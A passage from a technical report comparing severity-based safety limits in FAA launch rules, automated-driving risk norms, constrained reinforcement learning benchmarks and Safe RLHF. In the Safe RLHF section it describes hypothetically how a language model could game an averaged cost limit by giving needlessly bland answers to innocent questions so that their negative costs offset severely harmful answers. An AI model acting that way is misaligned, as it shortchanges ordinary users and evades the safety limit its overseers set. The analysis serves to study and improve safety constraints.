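By 2014, the FAA thought it could deal with both. Analysts could use realistic assumptions about where people are, and conditions that make one hazard worse usually make another milder. For a SpaceX launch in 2012, the estimates per million launches were 98 to 121 casualties from debris, fewer than 10 from toxic release and practically none from blast. The FAA compared injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which emergency medical staff use to rate them from 1 (minor) to 6 (not survivable). All three estimates include only injuries rated 3 (serious) or higher.

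Because the hazards share this threshold, the FAA can add them without choosing weights. Debris, gas and blast are causes of harm, and a limit on their total resembles the old Concorde limit on all catastrophic failure conditions together. But a death and a serious injury that heals completely each count as one casualty, while minor injuries are not counted, however many there are. The total is therefore a single budget that gives equal weight to all injuries rated 3 to 6.

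The example of the two rockets supports merging the limits, but it doesn't show how high the new limit should be. The FAA also raised the limit when it merged them, so a rocket whose only hazard was debris could now cause more than three times as many expected casualties as before. The US Air Force had adopted a combined limit of 100 per million in 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, and NASA had done the same. Every commercial mission to the International Space Station had also needed a waiver of the FAA's limits. By the rule of three, 5,000 launches without a casualty would only support a casualty rate below 600 per million, so they couldn't confirm that the rate was within the new limit.

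The FAA writes the limit with one significant digit, so an estimate of 149 per million rounds down to 1 × 10^-4 and passes. ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that this put the effective limit 50 per cent above Air Force and NASA practice. The FAA replied that the estimates are too uncertain for a second digit to be meaningful. For a new rocket with two successful flights, one accepted method gives a failure probability of 0.28, and there is about a 20 per cent chance that the true value is at least twice that. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the second digit, but it doesn't explain why the rounding should favour the operator. ACTA had suggested a limit of 9 × 10^-5, which also has one significant digit and would have passed only estimates below 95 per million.

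When the FAA merged the three hazards, it also separated launch from reentry. Previously, a spacecraft that returned to Earth had a single debris budget of 30 per million for both. SpaceX's first such mission, in 2010, needed a waiver because its total was 47 per million, although launch and reentry were each below 30. Each now has its own limit of 100 per million, because the operator checks the spacecraft in orbit before deciding to bring it down. Suborbital flights still have a single budget, because a vehicle that doesn't reach orbit has to come down.

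None of these limits applies to a whole year. The FAA expects to license 10,000 launches and reentries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If all of them reached the limit for the public, they would cause one casualty a year on average. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) attributes 217 commercial launches in 2025 to the United States. At the same limit, those launches would cause about 0.02 casualties on average.

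### One person, or a hundred at once

The expected number of casualties is the sum of everyone's individual probability of becoming a casualty. Without a further limit, a launch could expose one person who lives beside the launch pad to the whole 1 × 10^-4 risk. The individual limit of 1 × 10^-6 prevents this, because a total risk of 1 × 10^-4 must then be spread over at least 100 people. By 2014, the FAA had considered only one request to waive the individual limit. It refused, noting that reasonable measures can almost always reduce the risk to one person.

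The FAA has a different rule for rare accidents with many casualties. It uses conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens, regardless of how probable that failure is. An operator must consider every reasonably foreseeable type of failure in each significant period of flight, counting casualties in areas that the operator doesn't control.

| Conditional expected casualties | Requirement |
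|---|---|
| Up to 0.001 | No further protection against such accidents |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | A flight safety system, which can end a flight that goes wrong |
| Above 0.01 | A flight safety system that meets a stricter reliability standard |

Instead of relying on such a system, an operator can try to convince the FAA that the vehicle has already demonstrated sufficient reliability. The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes one acceptable way to do the analysis.

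Suppose two rockets each have one dangerous type of failure, and each exposes 1,000 people equally.

| | Launch A | Launch B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the failure | 1 in 10 | 8 in 10 million |
| Average casualties if it happens | 0.0008 | 100 |
| Expected casualties per launch | 8 × 10^-5 | 8 × 10^-5 |
| Risk to each exposed person | 8 × 10^-8 | 8 × 10^-8 |

Rocket A fails often, but only one failure in 1,250 injures anyone, and then only one person. Over 10 million launches, A would cause 800 accidents with one casualty each, and B would cause eight accidents with 100 casualties each. Both launches meet the limit for the public as a whole and are far below the individual limit. They differ only under the rule on conditional expected casualties. A's value is below the 0.001 threshold, so it needs no further protection, while B's is 100,000 times the threshold.

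B's operator would therefore need either the stricter kind of flight safety system or evidence of reliability. The operator would struggle to provide that evidence from experience alone, because supporting a failure probability of 8 in 10 million takes almost four million launches without the failure. As with aviation's ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe, the operator can't avoid a safeguard just by calculating a very low probability.

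The result still depends on how the operator groups failures. If B's operator combined the deadly failure with a harmless one that happens on one launch in ten, the average would fall from 100 casualties per failure to 0.0008, and B would need no further protection. Merging types of failure can make a launch look safer, the reverse of aviation's problem with splitting failure conditions. The FAA's wording limits such merging by covering every foreseeable type of failure and every significant period of flight, but someone must still judge what counts as one type.

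The FAA also has some discretion over the total. In April 2024, SpaceX asked the FAA to raise the limit for the public to 2 × 10^-4 for the first launches of its Starship rocket from Texas. Other recent proposals concern the rule on rare accidents. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* recommends redefining protection against high-consequence events and reviewing the risk criteria. In November 2026, the FAA proposed clarifying when an operator must abort a flight. It also proposed letting operators account for a spacecraft breaking apart when they assess whether an uncontrolled reentry could injure several people. Comments were due on 9 December, according to the law-firm summary *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026).

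### The quantitative risk norm for automated driving

Car manufacturers commonly follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Their engineers list possible malfunctions and the situations in which each would be dangerous. They then rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that this method fits automated driving poorly. The number of possible situations is practically unlimited, and how often a car gets into them depends on how it drives. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 metres per second squared. That is dangerous if a human driver expects stronger braking, but an automated car that detects the fault can slow down and keep a greater distance. Likewise, a reinforcement learning agent's policy determines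 which dangerous situations it meets.

Warg and colleagues therefore start from the harm. They divide outcomes into consequence classes by severity and set a maximum frequency for each. In their example, three classes cover injuries, up to and including death, and three cover undesirable events without injuries, such as frightening a pedestrian or denting another car. They call these limits, which apply to the whole vehicle, a quantitative risk norm.

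Engineers must then assign every conceivable incident to exactly one type, such as "collision with a pedestrian at under 10 km/h". Each type gets its own maximum frequency, which becomes a safety requirement for the developers. Because the types can include a category for everything else, it is easier to argue that these requirements are complete than it would be for requirements based on a catalogue of traffic situations, which always has gaps.

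The maximum frequency applies whatever the cause, including a software error, a broken part or a sensor that works poorly in fog. Aviation assigns failure rates to parts but not to software. The norm is therefore easier to apply to a learned driving policy, though developers still need evidence that the policy meets it.

### One incident, several severities

A collision at a given speed might bruise one pedestrian and kill another. Engineers can't simply assign each type of incident to one severity class. They have to estimate what share of its incidents ends in each class, and then add the contributions from all types:

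Σ_k p(j|k) f_k ≤ d_j for every class j.

Here f_k is the frequency of incident type k, p(j|k) is the probability that such an incident ends in class j, and d_j is the limit for that class. In one example from Warg and colleagues, 70 per cent of slow collisions cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones. Their inequality is strict, but this makes no practical difference.

The following invented case has two incident types, slow and fast collisions with pedestrians, and three classes.

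| Injury | Share of slow collisions | Share of fast collisions | Ceiling per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 75% | 30% | 20 |
| Severe | 6% | 50% | 2 |
| Fatal | 0% | 20% | 0.2 |

The remaining 19 per cent of slow collisions injure nobody. With s slow and f fast collisions per million hours, a vehicle has to meet three conditions:

- light injuries: 0.75s + 0.30f ≤ 20;
- severe injuries: 0.06s + 0.50f ≤ 2;
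- deaths: 0.20f ≤ 0.2.

If an engineer skipped this step and gave each type of collision the ceiling for its most common injury, slow collisions would be limited to 20 per million hours, the ceiling for light injuries, and fast ones to 2 per million hours, the ceiling for severe injuries. A vehicle at both limits would cause 2.2 severe injuries and 0.4 deaths per million hours. That is 10 per cent above the ceiling for severe injuries and twice the ceiling for deaths.

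Assigning each collision type to its worst possible injury avoids this but is far too strict. It would allow only two slow collisions and 0.2 fast ones per million hours, and the vehicle would use only between 8 and 20 per cent of each ceiling. With the three sums, the vehicle may have 25 slow collisions and one fast one per million hours. These would cause 19.05 light injuries, 2 severe injuries and 0.2 deaths, all within the ceilings.

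The sums also show which improvements would allow more collisions of another kind. If developers reduced fast collisions from 1 to 0.9 per million hours, the limits would allow almost 26 slow ones, because fast collisions would use less of the allowance for severe injuries.

The norm adds harm across causes, as the FAA does for launches. All types of collision count towards the same limit on deaths, so the FAA's objection about 90 and 31 casualties doesn't apply. Unlike the FAA's limit, the norm doesn't let fewer light injuries make up for more deaths. The FAA's change in 2016 is therefore an argument against separate limits for different causes of the same harm, but it has little bearing on separate limits for different severities.

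### The norm as costs in a CMDP

To train a driving policy under this norm, a designer needs three costs, one for each class of injury. The incident frequencies depend on the policy π, so the limits become

J_j(π) = Σ_k p(j|k) f_k(π) ≤ d_j for j = 1, 2, 3,

where J_j(π) is the expected total of cost j per million hours. The reward could be the distance that the car covers.

The simplest method is to wait for the outcome of a collision and add 1 to the cost for the injury that occurs. Alternatively, the designer can add the probability of each injury to its cost as soon as a collision happens. A slow collision then adds 0.75, 0.06 and 0 to the three costs, and a fast one adds 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Both methods give the same expected totals, but the second doesn't require simulating the injuries, and the algorithm learns about the risk of death from every fast collision instead of one in five.

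Separate limits also reduce the amount of testing needed. By the rule of three, developers need 15 million hours without a death to support the fatal ceiling of 0.2 per million hours. They need only 3 million hours without a fast collision, provided that 20 per cent of fast collisions are fatal.

But using one set of probabilities for a wide range of speeds can leave the agent with no reason to brake. Suppose "fast" covers 10 to 70 km/h and the car can no longer avoid hitting a pedestrian. The three costs are the same at 65 km/h as at 15, even though the pedestrian is much more likely to survive at 15. Warg and colleagues advise against very narrow speed bands because engineers have to turn each type into a requirement that they can test. A learning agent doesn't have this difficulty, so its designer can calculate the probabilities from the actual speed of each impact.

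The costs also set the penalties during training. If λ_1, λ_2 and λ_3 are the Lagrange multipliers for light, severe and fatal injuries, a fast collision reduces the agent's score by 0.30λ_1 + 0.50λ_2 + 0.20λ_3. The algorithm computes how much worse a fast collision is than a slow one from the injuries that each causes and from how close each injury class is to its ceiling, so the designer doesn't have to decide this.

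### Research since 2020

Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*. They turned limits on accidents, injuries and deaths into constraints on how a car drives. In their simulated case, a pedestrian may step into the road while another vehicle follows the automated car. Braking hard protects the pedestrian but can cause a rear-end collision. A limit on the number of collisions would count the two accidents equally, even if one is much more likely to be fatal. They report that considering several levels of injury improves safety.

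This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated case study. Gyllenhammar also helped write the 2020 proposal, and three of the new article's five authors work for Zenseact, a company that develops driving software. An independent comparison on real traffic data would be stronger evidence.

Other work from this group deals with checking whether systems meet the norm. A 2025 paper, *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, adapts a method that estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of less rare steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million might become six steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The adapted version estimates the probabilities of several injury levels at once, so developers don't need a separate simulation for each ceiling. In *A Methodology for Runtime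 Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues describe how a car could assess whether it is meeting the norm while it drives. The assessment would take into account the car's capabilities, the conditions outside and how well the car or other road users could prevent an accident.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) divides an acceptable level of risk among hazards. Engineers can first assume that the car behaves dangerously every time a certain situation occurs. If the resulting risk is a small fraction of the acceptable level, they can accept it. Otherwise they have to reduce the risk, and they provisionally reserve part of the acceptable level for that hazard. If the shares were fixed, a vehicle could exceed the limit for one hazard even though its total risk is low, as happened under the FAA's old rules. Provisional shares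 avoid this problem if engineers can move the unused part of one hazard's share to another.

An earlier application shows how a limit in the norm can restrict a car's speed. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) requires at least a million hours on average between certain accidents with pedestrians. If a car meets a pedestrian in its path once every T hours and hits that pedestrian with probability q, the average time between accidents is T/q. At 60 km/h on one kind of urban road, this average was 200,000 hours, a fifth of the required time, so the car could not drive at that speed until its developers had improved it.

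### Who gets hurt, and how many at once

A limit on deaths doesn't depend on who dies. Suppose human drivers in a city kill eight car occupants and two pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill two occupants and four pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from ten to six, but pedestrian deaths would double. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* criticises judging automated vehicles by such a net figure and discusses the transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. It cites a 2022 Law Commission report that recommends avoiding such transfers. Separate limits for each severity class wouldn't prevent them, because occupant and pedestrian deaths are in the same class.

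Warg and colleagues write that it would hardly be acceptable to use up the whole allowance for deaths on children because collisions with children are harder to avoid. But the limits for each severity class don't prevent this, so a developer would have to add limits for particular groups. The FAA's individual risk limit does something similar for people near a launch site, but such a limit would be harder to apply on the road, where people move around and nobody knows in advance who will meet which car.

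They also expect some people to find the norm controversial, since it openly states how many people a vehicle may kill or injure per hour of driving. They think similar judgements are implicit in existing standards. They don't propose values for the ceilings, and they regard how safe is safe enough as a partly political question.

The norm has no counterpart to the FAA's rule on rare accidents with many casualties. If a developer counts fatal incidents, an automated lorry that hits a full bus and kills 20 people would use no more of the fatal ceiling than a crash that kills one. Counting each death would correct this, but the norm would still treat one crash with 20 deaths the same as 20 crashes with one death each. A developer who considers the single crash worse could add a class for accidents with, say, ten or more deaths. This would require one more sum, one more cost, and an estimate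 of how often a collision with a bus kills that many people.

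## Safety Gym and Safe RLHF: one cost for every kind of harm

Warg and colleagues' proposal for automated driving keeps a separate limit for each severity class. Two influential projects in machine learning, Safety Gym (2019) and Safe RLHF (2023), instead set one limit on a single cost. Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks, and Safe RLHF is a method for training language models. Both start with detailed information about different kinds of harm, then merge it into that cost.

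### Five hazards, one limit

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to give researchers a common test for safe learning. A simulated robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The software includes five kinds of unsafe elements.

| Element | What it is | What brings a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the floor that the robot can drive through | Entering it |
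| Vase | A small, fragile block | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Button | One of several buttons, of which one is correct at a time | Pressing a wrong one |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touching it |

At every time step, Safety Gym returns a separate cost for each kind of element, normally 1 if the robot is interacting unsafely with that kind of element and 0 if not. It also returns an aggregate cost, which is either the sum of the separate costs or an indicator that equals 1 if any of them is positive. Users choose the limits, so they could build a CMDP with one limit for each kind of element.

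Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their own experiments, they use the indicator and "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint". They limit the expected total cost to 25 per run of 1,000 steps, so a robot may do something unsafe in 2.5 per cent of its steps on average. They give no reason for merging the costs or for choosing 25.

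Merging the costs affects 12 of the 18 tasks with safety limits. In the other six, only the circles on the floor carry a cost. Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six tasks for researchers with little computing power, and only two of those contain more than one kind of element that carries a cost.

The argument for using limits also supports setting separate limits for different kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the software, gives the example of a self-driving car whose developer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing the right penalty for each collision.

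A developer who wants at most 24 steps in floor circles and at most one step of contact with gremlins would likewise have to guess how to weight the two harms against each other, because the single limit weights them equally.

Ray and colleagues also observe that a safety requirement is usually met once the cost is low enough, and that reducing the cost further does not make the system usefully safer. Under a merged limit, a robot that reduces its cost from floor circles below that point can hit gremlins more often and still stay within the limit.

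### What the indicator cost leaves out

Because each separate cost is 0 or 1, the indicator equals the largest of them at each step. A robot standing in a floor circle therefore receives a cost of 1 whether or not it also pushes a vase.

Suppose one robot spends 10 steps in a circle and later pushes a vase for 10 steps, while another does both during the same 10 steps. Both robots cause each harm for 10 steps, but the first gets a total cost of 20 and the second gets 10. Summing the costs of the two harms would give both robots 20, but you still couldn't tell from the total which harm they had caused.

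The indicator's total is never below the total for any single kind of element, so a robot that meets the merged limit of 25 also has at most 25 unsafe steps of each kind. A developer who wanted a limit of 25 for every kind could use the indicator as a cautious approximation. But if the developer wanted to allow only one step of contact with gremlins, the merged limit would still allow 25.

The indicator also measures duration rather than the number of events, a distinction explained in the first section. Twenty-five separate one-step collisions with gremlins add up to the same cost as one 25-step stay in a floor circle. Ray and colleagues write that equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. That is a reasonable assumption for a single kind of harm, but for a mixture it holds only if a step of each kind is about equally bad.

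No standard task contains both gremlins and vases that incur a cost, so the robot never has to choose between them. But both add a cost of 1 per step, counted against the same limit of 25. Nothing in the simulation makes a gremlin more important than a vase, so the equal costs may not matter for comparing algorithms. A developer who used the same costs for a real robot, with fragile objects in place of the vases and people in place of the gremlins, would be counting a broken ornament as equal to an injury.

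### What the 2019 results measured

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and TRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that ignore costs, on all 18 tasks. They also tested Lagrangian versions of both, which adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at each update.

The next table gives the results at the end of training as a fraction of PPO's. "Excess cost" is how far the average total exceeds 25, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

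| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

If PPO averaged 125 unsafe steps on a task, 100 above the limit, an excess cost of 0.018 would mean 1.8 steps above the limit. The two Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned more than twice as much as either, but removed only about 40 per cent of PPO's excess cost. CPO's failure to meet the limit surprised Ray and colleagues, because an earlier paper had found it better at meeting limits.

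The averages combine very different results across tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51 per cent of PPO's reward in the easier tasks and 15 per cent in those with more obstacles. With the four-legged robot, it earned 5 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Each result comes from three training runs with hand-tuned settings, so the figures describe early baselines, not the best these algorithms can achieve.

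None of the figures shows how often a robot ran into any particular kind of element. The invented numbers below, for a task with buttons, illustrate what the figures could hide. In this example, no two harms happen at the same step.

| Unsafe steps per run | Floor circles | Wrong buttons | Gremlins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a limit | 110 | 30 | 10 | 150 |
| With a limit of 25 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

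The excess cost falls from 125 to zero, a perfect score, while contact with gremlins rises by half. This could happen if the detours around the floor circles lead through the gremlins' paths. Nothing in the algorithm would correct this, because any other mixture of costs totaling 25 meets the limit equally well.

Ray and colleagues set the excess to zero for any run below the limit, so a very safe run in one task can't make up for an unsafe run in another. But a low cost from one hazard can still offset a high cost from another within the same task. Researchers who repeat the experiments could check for this without changing the training, since the software already reports each hazard's cost separately.

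### From Safety-Gymnasium to CRAX

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) updated and extended Safety Gym after the physics software it relied on lost support. It kept most of the unsafe elements and the cost limit of 25, and added new robots and tasks. Its definition of a CMDP allows any number of costs, but it reports only one per task. In one task with buttons and a wheeled robot, for example, PPO averaged a cost of 399 and PPO-Lagrangian 12, but we don't know how much of that 12 came from gremlins and how much from other dangers.

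A single cost is enough for some of the new tasks, such as the velocity tasks, where the robot receives a cost only when it exceeds a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian reduced that cost by 98 per cent and the reward by 45 per cent. In another new task, a robotic hand throws a ball and must keep three finger joints within narrower ranges than they can physically reach. It receives a cost of 1 if any of the three is outside its range. The cost is therefore the same whichever joint bends too far, and no higher if all three do, which would matter if one joint were more fragile than the others.

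*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses Safety-Gymnasium to test a robot that plans ahead in a learned model of its surroundings. It too defines a CMDP with several costs, then uses only one "without loss of generality". The planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and estimates the reward and cost of each. In one version of the method, if enough sequences meet the cost limit, the planner selects those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it selects those with the lowest cost. Extending this method to two costs would require the designer to decide how to compare them, because one plan might have the lowest cost for gremlins and another the lowest cost for vases.

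But Huang and colleagues aim for nearly zero cost, and a single limit of exactly zero works as well as several. Costs in these tasks are never negative, so a robot whose total cost is zero has zero cost of every kind and meets every ceiling, whatever the weights. The earlier proof that one budget cannot match a severity table assumed ceilings above zero. A nearly zero total doesn't give the same guarantee. An average of one unsafe step per 1,000 would be an excellent score in Safety-Gymnasium, but the robot would be unusable if that step were always a collision with a person.

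Later benchmarks let the cost vary with the severity of the harm. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) has six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees its surroundings through a camera. A long fall costs more than a short one, and an explosion costs more if it harms several bystanders than if it harms one. This improves on a cost that is always 0 or 1, but all the harm in a task still counts against one budget.

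At the hardest level of one task, the agent collects weapons and receives a cost for carrying more than its capacity and a high cost for falling into a lethal acid pit. The size of the second cost determines how much a deadly fall counts relative to overloading. Tomilin and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have only one safety constraint and suggest using several in future work. They also provide versions in which any violation has immediate consequences, for applications such as nuclear reactors that leave no margin for error.

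*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a new benchmark that runs on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster. It still defines the problem with one cost and sets the limit at 25, as Safety Gym did seven years earlier, but the limit no longer means the same thing in every task. Some tasks add a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, such as when a restricted foot touches the ground. Others add more the deeper a foot steps into a danger zone or the higher a robot rises above a permitted height. A total of 25 might therefore be 25 steps of contact in one task and a few large violations in another.

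CRAX also merges different harms within a task. A walking robot receives a cost for stepping into danger zones and another for falling over. In the harder versions of a task where a robot drives in circles, leaving the permitted area and hitting an obstacle add to the same total. Tomilin and colleagues plot the robot's path for one run of this task. PPO circles outside the boundary for the whole run, while a constrained method stays inside and only briefly grazes an obstacle. The two harms can be told apart in the plot, but the published cost figures combine them.

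| Benchmark | How the cost works | Limit | Costs in the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 1 per unsafe step | 25 | One per task, although the software reports each kind |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 1 per unsafe step | 25 | One per task |
| HASARD | Often larger for worse harm | Differs between tasks | One per task |
| CRAX | 1 per unsafe step or larger for worse violations | 25 | One per task |

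### Why researchers keep one cost

A single cost makes it easy to rank algorithms and see how they trade reward against safety. In CRAX, an algorithm wins a task if it earns the highest reward among those with a cost below 25. Over eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, P3O won eight times but met the limit in only 71 per cent of cases, while PPO-Lagrangian won twice but met it in 96 per cent.

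With separate limits, the ranking would need a rule for comparing an algorithm that slightly exceeds the limit for gremlins with one that far exceeds the limit for floor circles. Extending a rule that Ray and colleagues already use would reduce this problem. They rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, and a benchmark with several limits could do the same by calling an agent safe only if it meets all of them. It could also publish the separate costs, even if the algorithms train on the total.

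Using a single cost probably also makes training more stable. Ji and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings. If the penalty changes too quickly, the agent swings between reckless and overcautious behaviour, and if it changes too slowly, learning suffers. Tomilin and colleagues likewise attribute PPO-Lagrangian's inconsistent safety to continual changes in the penalty. Each additional limit adds a penalty that must converge while the others are still changing, and a cost that the agent must learn to predict.

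This is a good reason to start with one cost when developing an algorithm, but a weaker reason to use one in a system that people will rely on, especially if the harms differ greatly in severity. Separate costs may also be easier to reuse. Ray and colleagues note that a cost for striking a human remains relevant whatever a robot is building. A total that mixes this harm with the hazards of one workshop would be harder to transfer to another.

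### How Safe RLHF learns a cost from people

A language model's answers can also cause harm, but no simulator can detect it the way Safety Gym detects contact with a vase. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people judge helpfulness and harm together, a detailed answer to a dangerous question may score well because it is helpful.

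In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train a cost model. The team overlaps with the one behind Safety-Gymnasium.

Annotators also check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, violence and breaches of privacy. They label an answer safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Like Safety Gym's indicator, the label is the same for one harm as for several.

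The cost model assigns a number C(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. It learns by minimising the following loss for each pair, where y_1 is the answer that annotators consider more harmful and y_2 is the other:

−log σ(C(x, y_1) − C(x, y_2)) − log σ(s_1 C(x, y_1)) − log σ(s_2 C(x, y_2)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and s_1 and s_2 are +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two make the cost positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones.

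The comparisons give the cost model some information about severity that the safety label lacks. Annotators who compare an insult with instructions for making a weapon decide which is worse, and their decisions replace a designer's weights. But the size of the cost mainly reflects how predictable those decisions are. According to the first term, annotators would consider an answer more harmful than another about 73 per cent of the time if it costs 1 more, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it costs 5 more. They might agree equally often that a crude insult is worse than a mild one and that a bomb recipe is worse than a crude insult. The two differences in cost would then be equal, even though the second pair differs more in harm.

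During training, the language model is the policy. It maximises its average reward subject to

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where the average runs over prompts and answers, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, as in the robot tasks. Dai and colleagues begin with a stronger requirement, a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They replace it with the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee something about every possible answer.

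Safe RLHF applied its method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds, collecting new judgements as the model improved. The share of harmful answers on the paper's test prompts fell from about 53 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful, so the gain in safety didn't come simply from refusing to answer. As with the robots, the overall share doesn't show whether the remaining harmful answers were rude remarks or dangerous instructions.

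### How harmless answers can pay for a harmful one

Safety Gym's costs never fall below zero, so a safe run can at most leave its allowance unused. In Safe RLHF, a harmless answer has a negative cost, which offsets the cost of harmful answers. Suppose harmless answers have an average cost of −4, a severely harmful answer has a cost of 12, and d = 0. Three harmless answers then offset one severely harmful answer, so the limit allows up to a quarter of all answers to be severely harmful.

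A stricter limit helps, but the language model can weaken its effect by answering more cautiously where caution isn't needed. The next table gives the largest permitted share of severely harmful answers.

| Average cost of a harmless answer | d = 0 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 25% | 6.25% |
| −6 | 33% | 16.7% |

If the model makes its answers to innocent questions blander, and the cost model lowers their cost from −4 to −6, the stricter limit permits almost three times as many severely harmful answers. The blander answers are worse for the people who ask innocent questions and do nothing to protect the people whom the severely harmful answers endanger. Adding thousands of recipe questions to the training data also lets the model give more harmful answers to questions about weapons, because the low costs of the recipe answers offset the high costs of the harmful ones.

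Dai and colleagues measured a low share of harmful answers, which suggests that their model didn't come near this worst case, but the limit itself doesn't rule it out. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can meet a limit on the average while some of its answers are overly restrictive and others remain unsafe. They replace that limit with one for every prompt.

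Rectifying a cost means replacing negative values with zero. In the example above, the three harmless answers would then count as 0 and the harmful one would still count as 12. The average would be 3 instead of 0, so the penalty would keep rising until the model stopped giving that answer. Peng and colleagues report that their method makes models safer than methods that limit the average.

A limit of zero on the rectified cost, like a limit of zero in SafeDreamer, allows no harm at all, so the model can't trade one harm for another. Trained models rarely reach exactly zero, though. Rectifying stops harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, but if the developer allows any cost above zero, mild and severe harm still share one budget. With an average cost of 0.12 allowed, the model could give severely harmful answers, each with a cost of 12, to 1 per cent of prompts, or mildly harmful answers,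 each with a cost of 1, to 12 per cent.

### Severity labels for language models

A later dataset from the Peking University group contains the labels that a severity table would need. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) describe about 265,000 question-answer pairs, annotated using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity (minor, moderate and severe). They used the labels to train a moderation model that takes severity into account, and comparisons between answers for RLHF.

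*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), from the same group, extends the approach to models that also process images. Its dataset again grades harm as minor, moderate or severe, but training still limits the output of a cost model, as in the original method, and sets no separate limit for each level of severity.

A developer could use such labels to set a separate ceiling for each level of harm during training. For each answer, a classifier would estimate the probabilities of minor, moderate and severe harm, and these would be the three costs. The average of each cost is the expected share of answers with that level of harm, and the ceiling would limit that share. The ceilings below are invented, and the last column applies the rule of three from an earlier section.

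| Severity | Ceiling: share of answers | Answers without such harm needed to support the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5% | 60 |
| Moderate | 0.5% | 600 |
| Severe | 0.01% | 30,000 |

None of these costs can be negative, so harmless answers would not offset harmful ones, and avoiding minor harm would not permit more severe harm. As with the drone's routes, a model could still concentrate its severely harmful answers on a few kinds of prompt. The developer could prevent this by setting separate limits for dangerous topics, but that would require more costs and more data.

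The classifier's mistakes would matter most for the strictest ceiling. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 1,000 as severe, the measured rate of severe harm would be ten times the ceiling even if the model never caused any. Training would then push the model to avoid whatever confuses the classifier, such as medical questions or crime fiction. If the classifier instead missed half of all severe answers, a model measured at the ceiling would be producing them at twice the permitted rate.

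## Training with a separate budget for each hazard

An agent that has to meet the limits in a severity table must learn to predict each kind of harm separately, and the training algorithm must set a separate penalty for each. Several teams have trained simulated robots, game characters and cars this way. Their results show that this can work with a handful of limits, but that adding more can make learning much harder.

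### One critic and one multiplier for each hazard

Most of these methods extend the Lagrangian training described in the first section. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set out one version in detail. They developed it at the game company Ubisoft, for characters that no player controls. With K hazards, the algorithm repeats four steps:

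1. The agent acts under its current policy. At each time step, the algorithm records the reward and whether each hazard occurred.
2. The algorithm updates one critic for the reward and one for each cost. A critic is a neural network that predicts the total reward or cost that will follow an action.
3. It changes the policy to favour actions with a high score, Q_r − λ_1 Q_1 − … − λ_K Q_K. Here Q_r is the predicted reward, Q_k is the predicted cost for hazard k, and λ_k is that hazard's Lagrange multiplier.
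4. It measures how often each hazard occurred recently and adjusts each multiplier: λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η(J_k − d_k)). Here J_k is the measured frequency, d_k is its limit, and the step size η sets the speed.

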